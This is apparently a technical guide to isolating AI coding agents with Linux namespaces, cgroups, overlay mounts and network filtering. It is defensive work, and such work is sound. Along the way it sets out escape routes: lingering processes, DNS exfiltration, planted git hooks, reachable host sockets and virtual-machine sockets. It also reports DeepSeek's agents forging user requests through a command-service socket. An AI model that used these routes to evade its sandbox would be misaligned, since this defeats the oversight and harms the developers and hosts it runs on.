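An agent might start a database for its tests and never stop it, and a hostile command might try to keep running after its sandbox shuts down. Without a PID namespace, the supervisor could try to kill the command's process group, a set of processes that can be signaled all at once. Shells use these groups to manage jobs. A session is a larger set, usually all the process groups that belong to one terminal.

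A program can leave its process group and session without privilege by starting a child that calls `setsid`. Services often do this to keep running after their user logs out. If the database has done so, it survives the signal and may keep its network port and keep writing to disk. Following the links from parent to child doesn't reliably find it either, because the process that started it may have exited. New processes can also appear while the supervisor is working through its list.

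No process can leave its PID namespace, whatever group or session it joins. To remove everything, the supervisor only has to kill process 1. The source code of Emelyanov and Bhattiprolu then proceeds in this order:

1. The kernel stops assigning PIDs in the namespace, so no process there can start another.
2. It sends `SIGKILL` to every remaining process.
3. It waits until all of them have gone.
4. It lets the supervisor collect the exit status of process 1.

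This works even against a fork bomb, which can create processes faster than a supervisor could kill them one by one. Older kernels blocked new PIDs only later in the shutdown, so a process could join the namespace after process 1 had died and still be running when the supervisor's wait ended. Biederman fixed this in *pidns* by making the kernel stop assigning PIDs as soon as process 1 dies. Once the wait returns, the supervisor can delete the sandbox's files without a leftover process still writing to them.

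The wait can take a long time because a process in the middle of certain kernel operations, such as a read from a network disk that has stopped responding, cannot die until the operation ends. The supervisor can also cause a deadlock. If it adds a command to a running sandbox with `setns`, that command's parent is outside the namespace, so process 1 cannot reap it. The kernel holds process 1 back until the supervisor reaps the command by collecting its exit status, so the supervisor has to do this before it waits for process 1.

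With `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL`, a supervisor crash can trigger the same shutdown. On Linux 5.14 and later, writing 1 to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file reliably kills every process in the group, even if the sandbox has no PID namespace.

### Why the sandbox needs a fresh /proc

`ps` and similar tools read `/proc`, a filesystem that the kernel generates on request, with one directory for each process. Each mount of `/proc` belongs to one PID namespace, by default that of the process that mounted it. It shows that namespace's processes and PIDs to every reader, even those in other namespaces. The agent's shell starts with a copy of the supervisor's mounts, so its `/proc` initially shows the host's processes.

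If the supervisor leaves the host's `/proc` in place, the process numbers it shows don't match the sandbox's own. The shell is process 1, but `/proc/1` describes the host's init program, and `ps` lists host processes under their host numbers. If the agent copies 4242 from that list into a `kill` command, the kernel looks up 4242 in the sandbox's numbering and finds either nothing or an unrelated process.

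The host's `/proc` also leaks information. By default, any user can read the command line of every process it shows, which sometimes includes a password. Each process's directory also gives access to its environment variables, open files and root directory. The kernel controls access to these by checking the reader's user ID and capabilities, without considering the PID namespace. If the sandbox runs under the developer's own account with no user namespace, a command in it may be able to read the keys of the developer's other programs, even though it cannot signal them.

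To prevent this, a process inside the new PID namespace mounts a fresh copy:

`mount -t proc proc /proc`

The new `/proc` covers the old one, and the sandbox's own mount namespace keeps the change from affecting the host. In the `clone3` example, the child should mount it in `set_up_files`. A supervisor that uses `unshare` has to start a child and have the child mount `/proc`. If the supervisor mounted it, the new `/proc` would show the host's processes, because the supervisor is still in the host's PID namespace.

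Container runtimes have had to send a helper process into the sandbox to mount `/proc`. Brauner, in *Merge patch series "procfs*, relays a warning from the developer Aleksa Sarai that when containers share a PID namespace, a privileged process already inside could interfere with the helper. Sarai's solution is the `pidns` mount option, which lets the supervisor choose the PID namespace that the new `/proc` shows. The supervisor needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` over that namespace, which must be its own or a descendant, and nobody can change the choice after the mount. Brauner (2025), in *[GIT PULL 00/12 for v6.18] vfs 6.18*, submitted the option for Linux 6.18.

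A sandbox that runs inside a container may be unable to mount `/proc`. Container runtimes usually cover some of the files in `/proc`, and a new mount would expose them. The kernel therefore refuses the mount to a process in a user namespace unless a fully visible copy already exists. Linux 7.2 makes an exception for the option `subset=pid`, according to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/fs/proc/root.c, branch v7.2.2* (2026). With this option, the new `/proc` contains only the part about processes, which runtimes cannot hide by covering it, so the mount reveals nothing they had hidden.

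### Limiting the number of processes

A PID namespace has its own numbering, but the host doesn't reserve any process numbers for it. Every process inside also takes a number on the host, so a fork bomb in the sandbox can use up the host's numbers. Then even an administrator cannot start a program to stop it. A memory limit may not stop the fork bomb in time. *Process Number Controller*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls it "trivial" to run out of processes without reaching a group's limit on kernel memory.

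The cgroup setting `pids.max` provides the missing limit on the number of processes. With `pids.max` at 128, the kernel refuses to create a 129th process and returns the error `EAGAIN`. Threads count toward the limit, so a build tool with 40 threads counts as 40. Sarai (2015) notes in the source code that a new cgroup starts with no limit of its own. The kernel applies the limit only when a process tries to start another, so the total can exceed 128 if the supervisor moves processes into a full group.

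After a fork bomb reaches the limit, its existing processes keep running and trying to fork, using processor time until the supervisor kills process 1. The slides from UT Austin recommend reading the counter in `pids.events` afterwards to find out whether the job hit the limit or failed for some other reason.

Since Linux 6.14, each PID namespace can have its own `pid_max`. New processes get PIDs below this value, so it indirectly limits how many processes can exist. The change was partly meant for compatibility. The system manager systemd raises the host's `pid_max` to 2²², about 4.2 million, but the 32-bit version of Android's C library cannot create threads if the value is above 65,535. The kernel checks each new process against the limits of its own namespace and every namespace above it, so a sandbox cannot exceed the host's limit by raising its own.

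Koutný, in *[PATCH 1/2] Revert "pid*, wanted to remove the feature. He argued that `pids.max` already did much the same and that users already struggled to tell which of several limits had stopped their program. The feature stayed, but Koutný (2025), in *pid*, changed its default so that new namespaces now start without a limit of their own instead of copying their parent's.

`pids.max` is a better choice than `pid_max` for containing an agent. The Linux kernel commit lets root in the user namespace that owns the PID namespace change `pid_max`, so an agent with root in its sandbox could raise it. The agent cannot change `pids.max` unless the supervisor gives it write access to the cgroup's files. `pid_max` also cannot go below 301, which is too high a limit for a small job.

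### Memory, processor time and machine-wide files

A PID namespace does not limit memory or processor time either, so the sandbox also needs the cgroup limits `memory.max` and `cpu.max`.

Besides the process directories, even a fresh `/proc` contains files about the whole machine, such as `/proc/meminfo` for memory, `/proc/cpuinfo` for processors and `/proc/loadavg` for recent workload. On a host with 256 GiB of memory, `/proc/meminfo` normally shows 256 GiB even if the sandbox's cgroup allows only 1 GiB. A program that sizes its cache from that figure may exceed the limit, and the kernel then kills it.

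An agent can also learn from these files what kind of host it is on, and a bug in the code that generates one of them can affect every sandbox on the machine, as in the crash on DeepSeek's platform. Mounting `/proc` with `subset=pid` leaves them out, but tools such as `free`, which reads `/proc/meminfo`, then stop working. More often, the supervisor mounts over selected files in the sandbox's mount namespace and leaves the rest readable.

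## How does a mount namespace decide which files a sandbox can reach?

A mount attaches a filesystem to a directory, which becomes its mount point. When a process opens `/home/dev/notes.txt`, the kernel starts at the process's root directory and follows the path one name at a time. If it reaches a mount point along the way, it continues at the top of the filesystem mounted there. Each mount namespace has its own list of mounts, so the same path can lead to different files in two namespaces, and a file has no path in a namespace where no mount leads to it.

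On its own, a new mount namespace hides nothing, because it starts as a copy of its creator's mounts. The function `set_up_files` in the `clone3` example has to build a smaller tree and then remove the copy. It could look like this:

```c
void set_up_files(void)
{
    struct mount_attr ro = {
        .attr_set = MOUNT_ATTR_RDONLY | MOUNT_ATTR_NOSUID
                  | MOUNT_ATTR_NODEV,
    };

    /* 1. stop mount events in both directions */
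    mount(NULL, "/", NULL, MS_REC | MS_PRIVATE, NULL);

    /* 2. a root: shared image below, private writable layer on top */
    mount("overlay", "/srv/job17/root", "overlay", 0,
          "lowerdir=/srv/image,upperdir=/srv/job17/upper,"
          "workdir=/srv/job17/work,userxattr");
    chdir("/srv/job17/root");

    /* 3. the project writable, the tools read-only */
    mount("/home/dev/project", "workspace", NULL, MS_BIND | MS_REC, NULL);
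    mount("/opt/tools", "tools", NULL, MS_BIND | MS_REC, NULL);
    syscall(SYS_mount_setattr, AT_FDCWD, "tools", AT_RECURSIVE,
            &ro, sizeof(ro));

    /* 4. a new /proc and a small /dev */
    mount("proc", "proc", "proc", MS_NOSUID | MS_NODEV | MS_NOEXEC, NULL);
    mount("tmpfs", "dev", "tmpfs", MS_NOSUID, "mode=755,size=64k");
    bind_devices();              /* null, zero, random and a few others */
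    mask_paths();                /* cover sensitive files in /proc */

    /* 5. switch to the new root and drop the old one */
    syscall(SYS_pivot_root, ".", ".");
    umount2(".", MNT_DETACH);
    chdir("/");
}
```

The example omits error checks, but a real supervisor has to stop at the first failure. If `pivot_root` failed and the child continued, the agent's shell would start in the host's file tree.

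### Keeping mount events apart

Although mount namespaces have separate lists of mounts, when a process mounts or unmounts something in one namespace, the kernel may repeat the change in others, depending on the parent mount's propagation type.

| Type of the sandbox's copy | A new mount on the host | A new mount in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Also appears in the sandbox | Also appears on the host |
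| Slave | Also appears in the sandbox | Stays in the sandbox |
| Private | Stays on the host | Stays in the sandbox |

Systemd marks every mount as shared at startup, so that a newly inserted disk shows up in all namespaces. That is a bad default for a sandbox. If a supervisor running as root creates a mount namespace without a user namespace and mounts a new `/proc` there, the new `/proc` also appears on the host, on top of the host's own, and `ps` stops working properly for everyone. Unmounting is riskier, because removing the sandbox's copy of a disk can remove the host's mount too.

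Step 1 prevents this by making all the copied mounts private. The `unshare` command does the same by default, but the `clone3` and `unshare` system calls do not. The step has to come first because a bind mount of a shared mount is also shared.

If the child also has a new user namespace, as in the example, the kernel turns shared mounts into slaves when it copies them. The sandbox then can't change the host's mounts, but a disk that an administrator mounts later could still appear in the sandbox. Step 1 also prevents this. A supervisor can check the result in `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo`, where shared mounts have a `shared:` tag and slaves have a `master:` tag.

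### A root from an overlay filesystem

An agent needs a complete set of system directories that it can change when it installs packages. An overlay filesystem provides this without slowly copying several gigabytes for every sandbox. It shows one or more read-only lower layers and a writable upper layer as a single tree.

Suppose the image in the lower layer contains `/etc/hosts`. When the agent reads the file, the kernel returns the data from the image. When the agent edits it, the kernel first copies the file to the upper layer, creating the directory `etc` there if necessary, and then changes the copy. If the agent deletes the file, the kernel puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the file from the combined tree. The image never changes, so a thousand sandboxes can share it. To reset a sandbox, the supervisor stops it and deletes its upper layer.

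Each sandbox needs its own upper directory and its own work directory. The work directory is an empty directory on the same filesystem as the upper directory, and the kernel uses it internally. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* calls the behavior undefined if two overlays share either directory. The `userxattr` option makes the overlay store its bookkeeping in file attributes that a process without host privileges can write.

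The first change to a file copies the whole file to the upper layer. If the agent appends one line to a 2 GB log in the image, or just opens the log for writing, the upper layer grows by 2 GB. Changing a file's permissions also triggers a full copy. The `metacopy` option postpones that copy until a program needs to change the data, but Brown warns against using it with layers from untrusted sources, since a crafted layer could point one file at the contents of another. The overlay doesn't limit the upper layer's size, but the project quotas described later can.

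When a process accesses a file on an overlay, the kernel first checks whether that process may access the file as it appears in the combined tree, then whether the process that created the overlay could perform the operation on the underlying layer. In the example the child creates the overlay, so the second check applies an ordinary user's rights on the host. If the supervisor creates the overlay as the host's root, the second check will rarely block anything.

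### Binding the workspace and its owners

A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second place without copying any data. When the agent edits `/workspace/main.py`, the developer sees the change immediately in `/home/dev/project/main.py`, because both paths lead to the same file. The example binds recursively, so any disk mounted below the project also appears under `/workspace`. In a new user namespace, the kernel refuses a non-recursive bind if it would leave out a locked mount and expose the files underneath it.

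The agent may still be unable to write to the project. On the host, the project's files belong to the developer, user 1000, while the sandbox's root is user 100000. User 1000 isn't in the sandbox's range of user IDs, so even the sandbox's root can't change the files. If the files were given to user 100000, the developer would no longer own them.

An ID-mapped mount solves this by translating owners for one mount and leaving the disk alone. *mount_setattr(2)* explains that the kernel takes the translation from a user namespace, and that a supervisor may create one just for this purpose. For the project, its map would need one line:

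`1000 100000 1`

Files that belong to user 1000 on disk appear to belong to user 100000 through this mount, and the sandbox maps 100000 to root. Files that the agent creates as root belong to the developer on disk. Groups need a similar line.

Reusing the sandbox's own map, `0 100000 65536`, would be a mistake for the project, though simpler, because the sandbox's root would correspond to user 0 on the disk. The agent could then leave files there that belong to the host's real root, including setuid programs. The same map is right for the image because it makes the image's system files belong to the sandbox's root, and the overlay never writes to the image.

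Only a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace where the filesystem was originally mounted can create an ID-mapped mount. For a host disk, that means host privileges. The mount must also be detached, meaning that it exists only as a file descriptor and has never been attached to a mount tree. A privileged supervisor can prepare such a mount and pass the descriptor to the child, which attaches it. XFS and ext4 have supported ID-mapped mounts since Linux 5.12, and overlay filesystems have accepted ID-mapped layers since 5.19.

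### A new /proc and a small /dev

The child has to mount the new `/proc` before step 5, while the copy of the host's `/proc` is still there, because the kernel allows the mount only if a fully visible `/proc` already exists.

The host's `/dev` contains entries for disks and other hardware. The example replaces it with a small in-memory filesystem that holds only the devices ordinary programs expect. Docker's default set, according to source code published by Google, is `null`, `zero`, `full`, `random`, `urandom`, `tty`, `console` and `ptmx`. A process in a user namespace can't create device files, so `bind_devices` creates empty files and binds the host's devices over them. The exception is `ptmx`, which opens new terminals and should come from the sandbox's own instance of the `devpts` filesystem.

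### Switching roots, and why chroot is weaker

`pivot_root` makes a new mount the root of the whole namespace and moves the old root to a directory beneath it. It also switches every process in the namespace whose root or working directory was the old root to the new one. The new root must be a mount point. The overlay already is one, and an ordinary directory becomes one when the supervisor bind-mounts it onto itself. The kernel refuses the call if the parent mount of either the new root or the current root is shared. A supervisor that skipped step 1 and did not create a user namespace could therefore get an error here, because the copied mounts would still be shared.

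The example uses a short sequence from *pivot_root(2)* that avoids creating and deleting the usual temporary directory for the old root. Passing `.` for both arguments stacks the old root on top of the new one, and `umount2` then removes the old root and all its submounts. `MNT_DETACH` takes the old tree out of the namespace even if something is still using it.

The older call `chroot` only changes the directory where a process's absolute paths begin. The *chroot(2)* man page says the call is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". After the call, the host's mounts remain in the namespace, the working directory is unchanged, and open file descriptors still work.

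The main weakness is in the handling of `..`, the name for the parent directory. The kernel stops a process from climbing with `..` only at that process's own root directory, so a process whose working directory is outside that root can climb to the top of the host's tree. A process with `CAP_SYS_CHROOT`, which root in a sandbox normally has, can put itself in this position. An unprivileged process can also end up there if someone outside the sandbox moves the process's working directory out of the restricted tree. After `pivot_root` and the removal of the old root, the host's tree is no longer above the sandbox's root, so a process can't reach it by climbing.

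### Read-only mounts

Older programs make a bind mount read-only with a second call to `mount`, but this changes only the topmost mount, even if the program asks for recursion. If the host has a separate disk mounted at `/opt/tools/cache`, a recursive bind of `/opt/tools` brings that disk into the sandbox, and the second call leaves it writable. *[PATCH v2 04/39] fs*, which proposed `mount_setattr`, argued that making the old call recursive would probably break existing programs.

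`mount_setattr`, available since Linux 5.12, changes the whole tree at once when called with `AT_RECURSIVE`. The call fails with `EBUSY` if a process has a file open for writing on any of the mounts. The example also sets `MOUNT_ATTR_NOSUID`, which makes the kernel ignore setuid bits on the tools, and `MOUNT_ATTR_NODEV`, which prevents access to device files there.

The read-only setting applies to the mount, so the host can still update the tools through `/opt/tools`, and the agent sees the new versions. A read-only mount doesn't stop a process from connecting to a socket, so the agent can still send Docker commands if Docker's control socket is bound read-only into the sandbox.

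### Mounts that the sandbox cannot undo

Root in the sandbox has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its user namespace and can mount and unmount filesystems. It could otherwise undo protections set up on the host, so the kernel locks the mounts it copies from a mount namespace into one that belongs to a less privileged user namespace.

The man page *mount_namespaces(7)* gives the example of an administrator who binds `/dev/null` over `/etc/shadow`, the file of password hashes. A process in new user and mount namespaces gets copies of the bind mount and the mount beneath it, but trying to unmount the bind mount fails with `EINVAL`. The process can add another mount on top and later remove it. It can also remove the whole inherited tree, as step 5 does, because this reveals no hidden files. Mount settings such as read-only and `nosuid` are locked in the same way.

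However, the kernel doesn't lock anything the sandbox sets up for itself, including what `set_up_files` does, because that function runs inside the new namespaces. If the agent's shell still has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, it can make the tools writable again or remove a cover from `/proc`. The supervisor should make the child give up this capability permanently before the shell starts. The agent could still get the capability in another user namespace that it creates, but it could only use it on mounts in a new mount namespace, where all the copied mounts would be locked. The supervisor can also create this second pair of namespaces itself and start the shell there, which lets the agent mount things of its own.

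The UAPI Group's *Kernel Features*, a wish list of changes to Linux, includes a more direct remedy that is still only an idea. A new flag for `mount_setattr` would lock properties such as read-only on a chosen mount or subtree, so that even a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` could not change them.

Locks can also block legitimate work. Before Linux 7.1, a process in new user and mount namespaces could not unmount the `/proc` it had inherited, even to replace it. Now it can insert another mount beneath the old `/proc`. The lock moves to the inserted mount, which keeps the directory underneath hidden, so the process can then unmount the old `/proc` (Brauner, *Merge tag 'vfs-7.1-rc1.mount.v2'*).

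### Masking parts of /proc and /sys

Some files in `/proc` and `/sys` expose or control the whole machine. `/proc/kcore` presents the kernel's memory as a file, and writing one letter to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` can restart the host. Container runtimes block access to such paths by mounting something over them, usually `/dev/null` over a file and an empty read-only filesystem over a directory.

The container runtime containerd has a default list, which appears in source code for version 1.7.12 published by NetApp:

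| Treatment | Subject | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Kernel memory and the list of stored keys | `/proc/kcore`, `/proc/keys` |
| Masked | Hardware, firmware and power use | `/sys/firmware`, `/proc/acpi`, `/proc/scsi`, `/proc/asound`, `/sys/devices/virtual/powercap` |
| Masked | Timers, delays and scheduling | `/proc/sched_debug`, `/proc/timer_list`, `/proc/timer_stats`, `/proc/latency_stats` |
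| Read-only | Kernel settings and controls | `/proc/sys`, `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, `/proc/irq`, `/proc/bus`, `/proc/fs` |

These covers matter most when root in the sandbox is also root on the host. With a user namespace, ordinary file permissions already block many of the same files, and the covers are a second barrier. The example doesn't mount `/sys`, so it only has to cover paths in `/proc`. The covers are hard to create safely, and mistakes have led to escapes from runc, as a later section describes.

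### What the sandbox can still reach

Inherited file descriptors keep working after step 5 removes the old root. A descriptor for a host directory is worse than one for a single file, because a process can open files below the directory and use `..` to go above it.

The namespace also does not protect anything that the supervisor binds in. A writable project directory usually contains files that the developer's own tools will later execute. Git, for example, runs scripts from `.git/hooks` when someone commits. An agent can write such a script from inside its sandbox, and the developer's next commit will run it on the host with the developer's full rights. Build files, test configurations and editor settings can work the same way.

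A second, read-only bind mount of `.git` protects the hooks and the Git settings that can also name programs to run, but it prevents the agent from committing. Giving the agent a separate clone is safer because the developer can fetch the agent's commits from it without receiving its hooks or settings. The fetched code is still the agent's, so the developer should review it or run its build and tests in a sandbox too.

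Mounting over individual files in a shared directory is an unreliable way to hide them. Since Linux 3.18, a process in one namespace can delete or replace a file that is a mount point only in another, which removes the mount. Suppose a supervisor hides the project's `.env` file, which contains API keys, by binding `/dev/null` over it in the sandbox. If the developer edits the file on the host and the editor saves it by renaming a new file over the old one, the mount disappears and the agent can read the new keys. It is better to keep such files out of the shared directory.

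The supervisor must also be careful with mount points that an agent can modify. If an earlier run replaced the directory `workspace` with a symbolic link, a supervisor that followed the link would mount the project somewhere else, possibly outside the sandbox's tree. Brauner (2023), in *Mounting into mount namespaces*, says such attacks used to be common against container software. The supervisor can get a safe descriptor for the mount point by opening the path with the newer call `openat2` and setting it to refuse symbolic links.

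The same article describes how to add a directory to a running sandbox. The supervisor calls `open_tree` with `OPEN_TREE_CLONE` to get a detached copy of the mount, enters the sandbox's user and mount namespaces with `setns`, and attaches the copy with `move_mount`. Before `open_tree` and `move_mount` existed, runtimes had to set up a shared mount when the container started so that they could pass later mounts through it, and the program inside could break this by unmounting the shared mount in the container.

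### Starting without a copy

The method in the example copies all of the host's mounts and then throws them away. On a basic system that is about 30 mounts, according to Brauner, in *Merge patch series "mount: add OPEN_TREE_NAMESPACE"*. He gives no timings, but says that the work becomes a bottleneck when thousands of namespaces start in parallel, because they compete for the same kernel lock. New flags let a supervisor avoid the copy:

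| Flag | System call | Value | What the new namespace contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OPEN_TREE_NAMESPACE` | `open_tree` | 0x2 | An existing directory tree as its root |
| `FSMOUNT_NAMESPACE` | `fsmount` | 0x2 | A newly created filesystem as its root |
| `CLONE_EMPTY_MNTNS` | `clone3` | 0x2000000000 | One empty directory that nobody can change |
| `UNSHARE_EMPTY_MNTNS` | `unshare` | 0x100000 | The same empty directory |

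`OPEN_TREE_NAMESPACE` was already in the kernel when the other flags arrived in Linux 7.1. It replaces creating a namespace and then calling `pivot_root` with a single step. The supervisor specifies a prepared directory and gets back a descriptor for a new mount namespace, which a process can enter with `setns`, so no temporary helper process is needed. The caller needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` only in its own user namespace. If that user namespace doesn't own the caller's current mount namespace, the kernel locks the mounts it copies.

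Brauner (2026) added `FSMOUNT_NAMESPACE` in *fsmount* for a root that isn't mounted anywhere yet. A supervisor could configure the layers of the overlay in step 2, then use `FSMOUNT_NAMESPACE` to put the result straight into a new namespace.

With `CLONE_EMPTY_MNTNS`, the child starts with a single mount of nullfs, a filesystem that consists of one permanently empty directory. The child then mounts a real filesystem on top and must call `chroot` to enter it, because its root is still the empty directory underneath. Using `chroot` is safe here because there are no host files underneath to escape to. The kernel's test, *clone3_empty_mntns_test.c* (Brauner, 2024), follows this sequence and checks that the parent's mounts don't change.

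The values in the table come from the merged kernel headers. Brauner's message for the 7.1 merge gives 0x400000000 for `CLONE_EMPTY_MNTNS`, but the header assigns that bit to `CLONE_AUTOREAP`. A program that used the value from the message would request automatic reaping of the child instead of an empty mount namespace. The test file has the correct value for `CLONE_EMPTY_MNTNS` but treats 0x800000000 as unused, while the header assigns it to `CLONE_NNP`. Programs should use the flag names from the header instead of hard-coded values.

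If the mount namespace starts empty, the child can't bind `/home/dev/project` by name, because that path doesn't exist for it. The supervisor has to open detached copies of the project and the tools before calling `clone3`, and the child attaches them with `move_mount`. `/proc` needs similar treatment if the sandbox has a user namespace, because the kernel requires a visible copy before it allows a new mount, and the empty namespace has none. If the supervisor forgets a directory, the agent has to work without it, whereas a forgotten step in the older method can leave the host's files in reach.

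## What does a network namespace cut off, and how is limited access restored?

With `CLONE_NEWNET`, the agent's shell starts with its own separate copy of the kernel's networking. According to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, each network namespace has its own:

- network devices, also called interfaces, with their addresses
- routing tables, which the kernel uses to choose a device for each destination
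- firewall rules
- port numbers, so two sandboxes can each run a web server on port 8080
- network information in `/proc/net` and many of the settings in `/proc/sys/net`
- abstract Unix sockets, which are local channels with a name but no file

A new network namespace starts almost empty, not as a copy of the old one. As in the UT Austin example, its only interface is loopback, which a machine uses to talk to itself, and loopback is down at first. With no other interface and no routes, no packet can leave. If the agent tries to connect to a website by IP address, the kernel returns "Network is unreachable".

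Connections to 127.0.0.1 fail too until someone brings loopback up with `ip link set lo up`. The supervisor should do this before the agent's shell starts, because many test suites start a local server and connect to it.

Root in the sandbox can create more interfaces, but they can't reach anything outside the sandbox unless something outside connects to them. Root also can't take the host's network card, because a physical device belongs to one network namespace at a time and moving it requires `CAP_NET_ADMIN` over the namespace it is in.

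### What still crosses the boundary

Programs communicate through several types of socket, and a network namespace controls only some of them.

| Type of socket | What decides whether a sandboxed process can reach it |
|---|---|
| Internet socket (TCP or UDP) | The interfaces, routes and firewall rules of the namespace where a program created the socket |
| Unix socket with a path | The mount namespace and file permissions |
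| Abstract Unix socket | The network namespace |
| Virtual-machine socket | Since Linux 7.0, a setting of the network namespace; before that, no namespace |

A program connects to an ordinary Unix socket by its file path. A process in an isolated network namespace can therefore still use any such socket whose path it can reach, as bjencks (2013) notes in a comment on *Namespaces in operation, part 4*. Docker's control socket is one example.

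The sandbox's own sockets also need protection. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents tried to forge user requests by writing directly to the socket of the service that runs their commands. The platform now restricts access with AppArmor, a kernel feature that limits which files and sockets a program may use, even if it runs as root in the sandbox.

Abstract Unix sockets, by contrast, have no path, so a mount namespace can't hide them. *Security Policy*, part of the documentation for agent-sandbox, a tool for running coding agents on shared research computers, lists this as a known limitation. The tool's mount namespace hides sockets that have paths, but sandboxes that share the host's network can still reach the host's abstract sockets. To block both types, a sandbox needs a network namespace as well as a mount namespace.

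Connections that the shell inherits from the supervisor also keep working, like the one to a model provider in the earlier example. An unconnected internet socket from the host can be riskier, because the agent can choose where to connect it. The kernel developer ebiederm (2013), in a comment on *Namespaces in operation, part 1*, explains that the kernel uses the socket to determine which addresses and firewall rules apply, so the host's would apply instead of the sandbox's. A process outside the sandbox can also send an open socket to the agent over a Unix socket, so anyone writing a helper program that accepts requests from the sandbox must be careful about which descriptors it returns.

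Virtual-machine sockets connect a virtual machine to its host, the machine that runs it. They use a numeric context ID (CID) instead of an IP address. Before Linux 7.0, the kernel ignored network namespaces for these sockets (Garzarella, 2026, *AF_VSOCK*), so a sandboxed process could connect to a listening service in any virtual machine on the host. If the host was itself a virtual machine, the process could also try to reach services on that virtual machine's own host.

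Linux 7.0 gives each network namespace one of two modes. In `global` mode, the default, namespaces share these sockets as before. In `local` mode, a process can use them only to communicate within its own namespace. It can't reach the host through them either, because the drivers for that connection don't support namespaces yet and work only in `global` mode.

A supervisor therefore has to request isolation by writing `local` to `/proc/sys/net/vsock/child_ns_mode` before it creates the sandbox. The new namespace keeps that mode permanently. Once the setting has been written, any attempt to change it fails with `EBUSY`. To avoid fixing the choice for the whole host, the supervisor can create an intermediate network namespace, set the mode there and start the sandbox from it. On older kernels, a seccomp filter can block the creation of virtual-machine sockets, because the `socket` call passes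 the kind of socket in a register the filter can read.

### Three ways to restore access

Many tasks need some network access. Suppose the agent runs `pip install requests` to install a Python library. The installer, pip, asks `pypi.org`, the main index of Python packages, which versions exist. It then downloads the chosen file from `files.pythonhosted.org`. Both connections use HTTPS on port 443. The supervisor can provide a path for them in three ways:

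| Method | Needs privileges on the host | Can filter by |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Ethernet pair | Yes | Address, port and protocol; domain name with an extra filter |
| User-space network stack | No | Whole protocols; anything finer needs separate firewall rules |
| Proxy through a Unix socket | No | Domain name, address and port |

### A virtual Ethernet pair

A virtual Ethernet pair, or veth pair, is two network interfaces joined like the ends of a cable. The supervisor puts one end in the sandbox and keeps the other on the host. For the shell with PID 48213 on the host, the commands could be:

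```sh
ip link add job17 type veth peer name eth0 netns 48213
ip address add 10.0.17.1/30 dev job17
ip link set job17 up

nsenter -t 48213 -n ip address add 10.0.17.2/30 dev eth0
nsenter -t 48213 -n ip link set eth0 up
nsenter -t 48213 -n ip route add default via 10.0.17.1
```

The host end is `job17` and the sandbox end is `eth0`. The last command tells the sandbox to send all other traffic to the host. The host then has to forward packets, which requires the setting `net.ipv4.ip_forward`, and it needs firewall rules to decide which ones. In these rules, 203.0.113.10 stands for the package server and 198.51.100.53 for a DNS server, which translates domain names into addresses:

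```
table inet job17 {
    chain forward {
        type filter hook forward priority filter;
        oifname "job17" ct state established accept
        oifname "job17" drop
        iifname "job17" ip daddr 203.0.113.10 tcp dport 443 accept
        iifname "job17" ip daddr 198.51.100.53 udp dport 53 accept
        iifname "job17" drop
    }
    chain input {
        type filter hook input priority filter;
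        iifname "job17" drop
    }
    chain postrouting {
        type nat hook postrouting priority srcnat;
        ip saddr 10.0.17.2 masquerade
    }
}
```

The download then takes this route:

1. pip asks the DNS server for the address of `pypi.org`, then sends a packet to that address through `eth0`.
2. The packet arrives at `job17` on the host. The `forward` rules accept it because the address and port match.
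3. The `masquerade` rule replaces the source address, 10.0.17.2, with the host's own. This is network address translation, and it is necessary because servers on the internet can't reply to a private address.
4. When the reply arrives, the kernel recognises the connection, restores the sandbox's address and sends the packet back through `job17`.

The `input` chain covers packets addressed to the host itself, which never pass through `forward`. Without it, the agent could connect to services on the host through 10.0.17.1 or the host's other addresses. The `inet` table covers both IPv4 and IPv6. With rules for IPv4 alone, the sandbox might be able to send traffic out over IPv6.

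Root in the sandbox can change `eth0` and its routes, but it can't change the rules, which belong to the host's network namespace. When the sandbox's namespace ends, the kernel destroys the veth pair. The host's rules remain until the supervisor deletes them, and they would apply to any new interface named `job17`.

These rules match IP addresses rather than domain names. PyPI uses a content delivery network, a shared set of servers that also carries unrelated websites, so a rule that permits PyPI's addresses can permit other sites too. The addresses also change. A mirror, which is a private copy of the package index, avoids both problems if it has its own fixed address.

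The agent can also leak secrets through the rule that allows DNS. It can put secret text into a domain name and look it up, and the DNS server will pass the name on to whoever runs that domain. If the agent needs only a few servers, the supervisor can list them in the sandbox's `/etc/hosts` file and block DNS.

Filtering by domain name takes an extra program, such as *g0efilter* (2026), a small container that other containers send their traffic through. It can check DNS lookups or read the server name that a program normally sends unencrypted when it opens an encrypted connection. A program can evade the first check by connecting directly to an address, and the second by stating an allowed name while connecting to a different server. A filter that reads names must therefore also check that the address belongs to the name.

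### A user-space network stack

A supervisor without root privileges can't attach a veth pair to the host's network, but it can run an ordinary program, such as pasta, that makes connections for the sandbox. According to Arch Linux's *passt(1)*, pasta creates a tap device in the sandbox's network namespace. A tap device is an interface whose packets go to a program instead of a cable.

When pip connects to `pypi.org`, the kernel sends the packets to the sandbox's tap device. pasta reads them, opens an ordinary TCP socket on the host to the same destination, and passes data between the socket and the tap device, so PyPI receives a connection from the host. By default, the sandbox has the host's IP address and routes, so most programs work without changes.

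The defaults suit a developer who wants a container to behave like the host, but they are too generous for an untrusted agent:

- A connection to the address of the network's gateway, usually the local router, goes to the host's own loopback address instead.
- A connection to a port on the sandbox's loopback can reach a service on the same port of the host's loopback. A database that accepts only local connections may then accept the agent's.
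- If the agent starts a server, pasta notices within about a second and opens the same port on the host.

A stricter command turns these off:

```sh
pasta --config-net --no-map-gw \
      -t none -u none -T none -U none \
      --dns-forward 169.254.1.1 48213
```

`--no-map-gw` removes the special treatment of the gateway address. The lowercase options stop forwarding from the host to the sandbox, and the uppercase ones stop it in the other direction. pasta forwards DNS queries sent to the `--dns-forward` address to the host's DNS server. The sandbox's `/etc/resolv.conf` should name that address.

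Host services on loopback matter because they often trust every local program. *Network filter*, another page of the agent-sandbox documentation, gives the example of a mail server on a shared research computer. The server accepts mail from any local user without a password and sends it in that user's name, so an agent that reached it could send mail as the developer.

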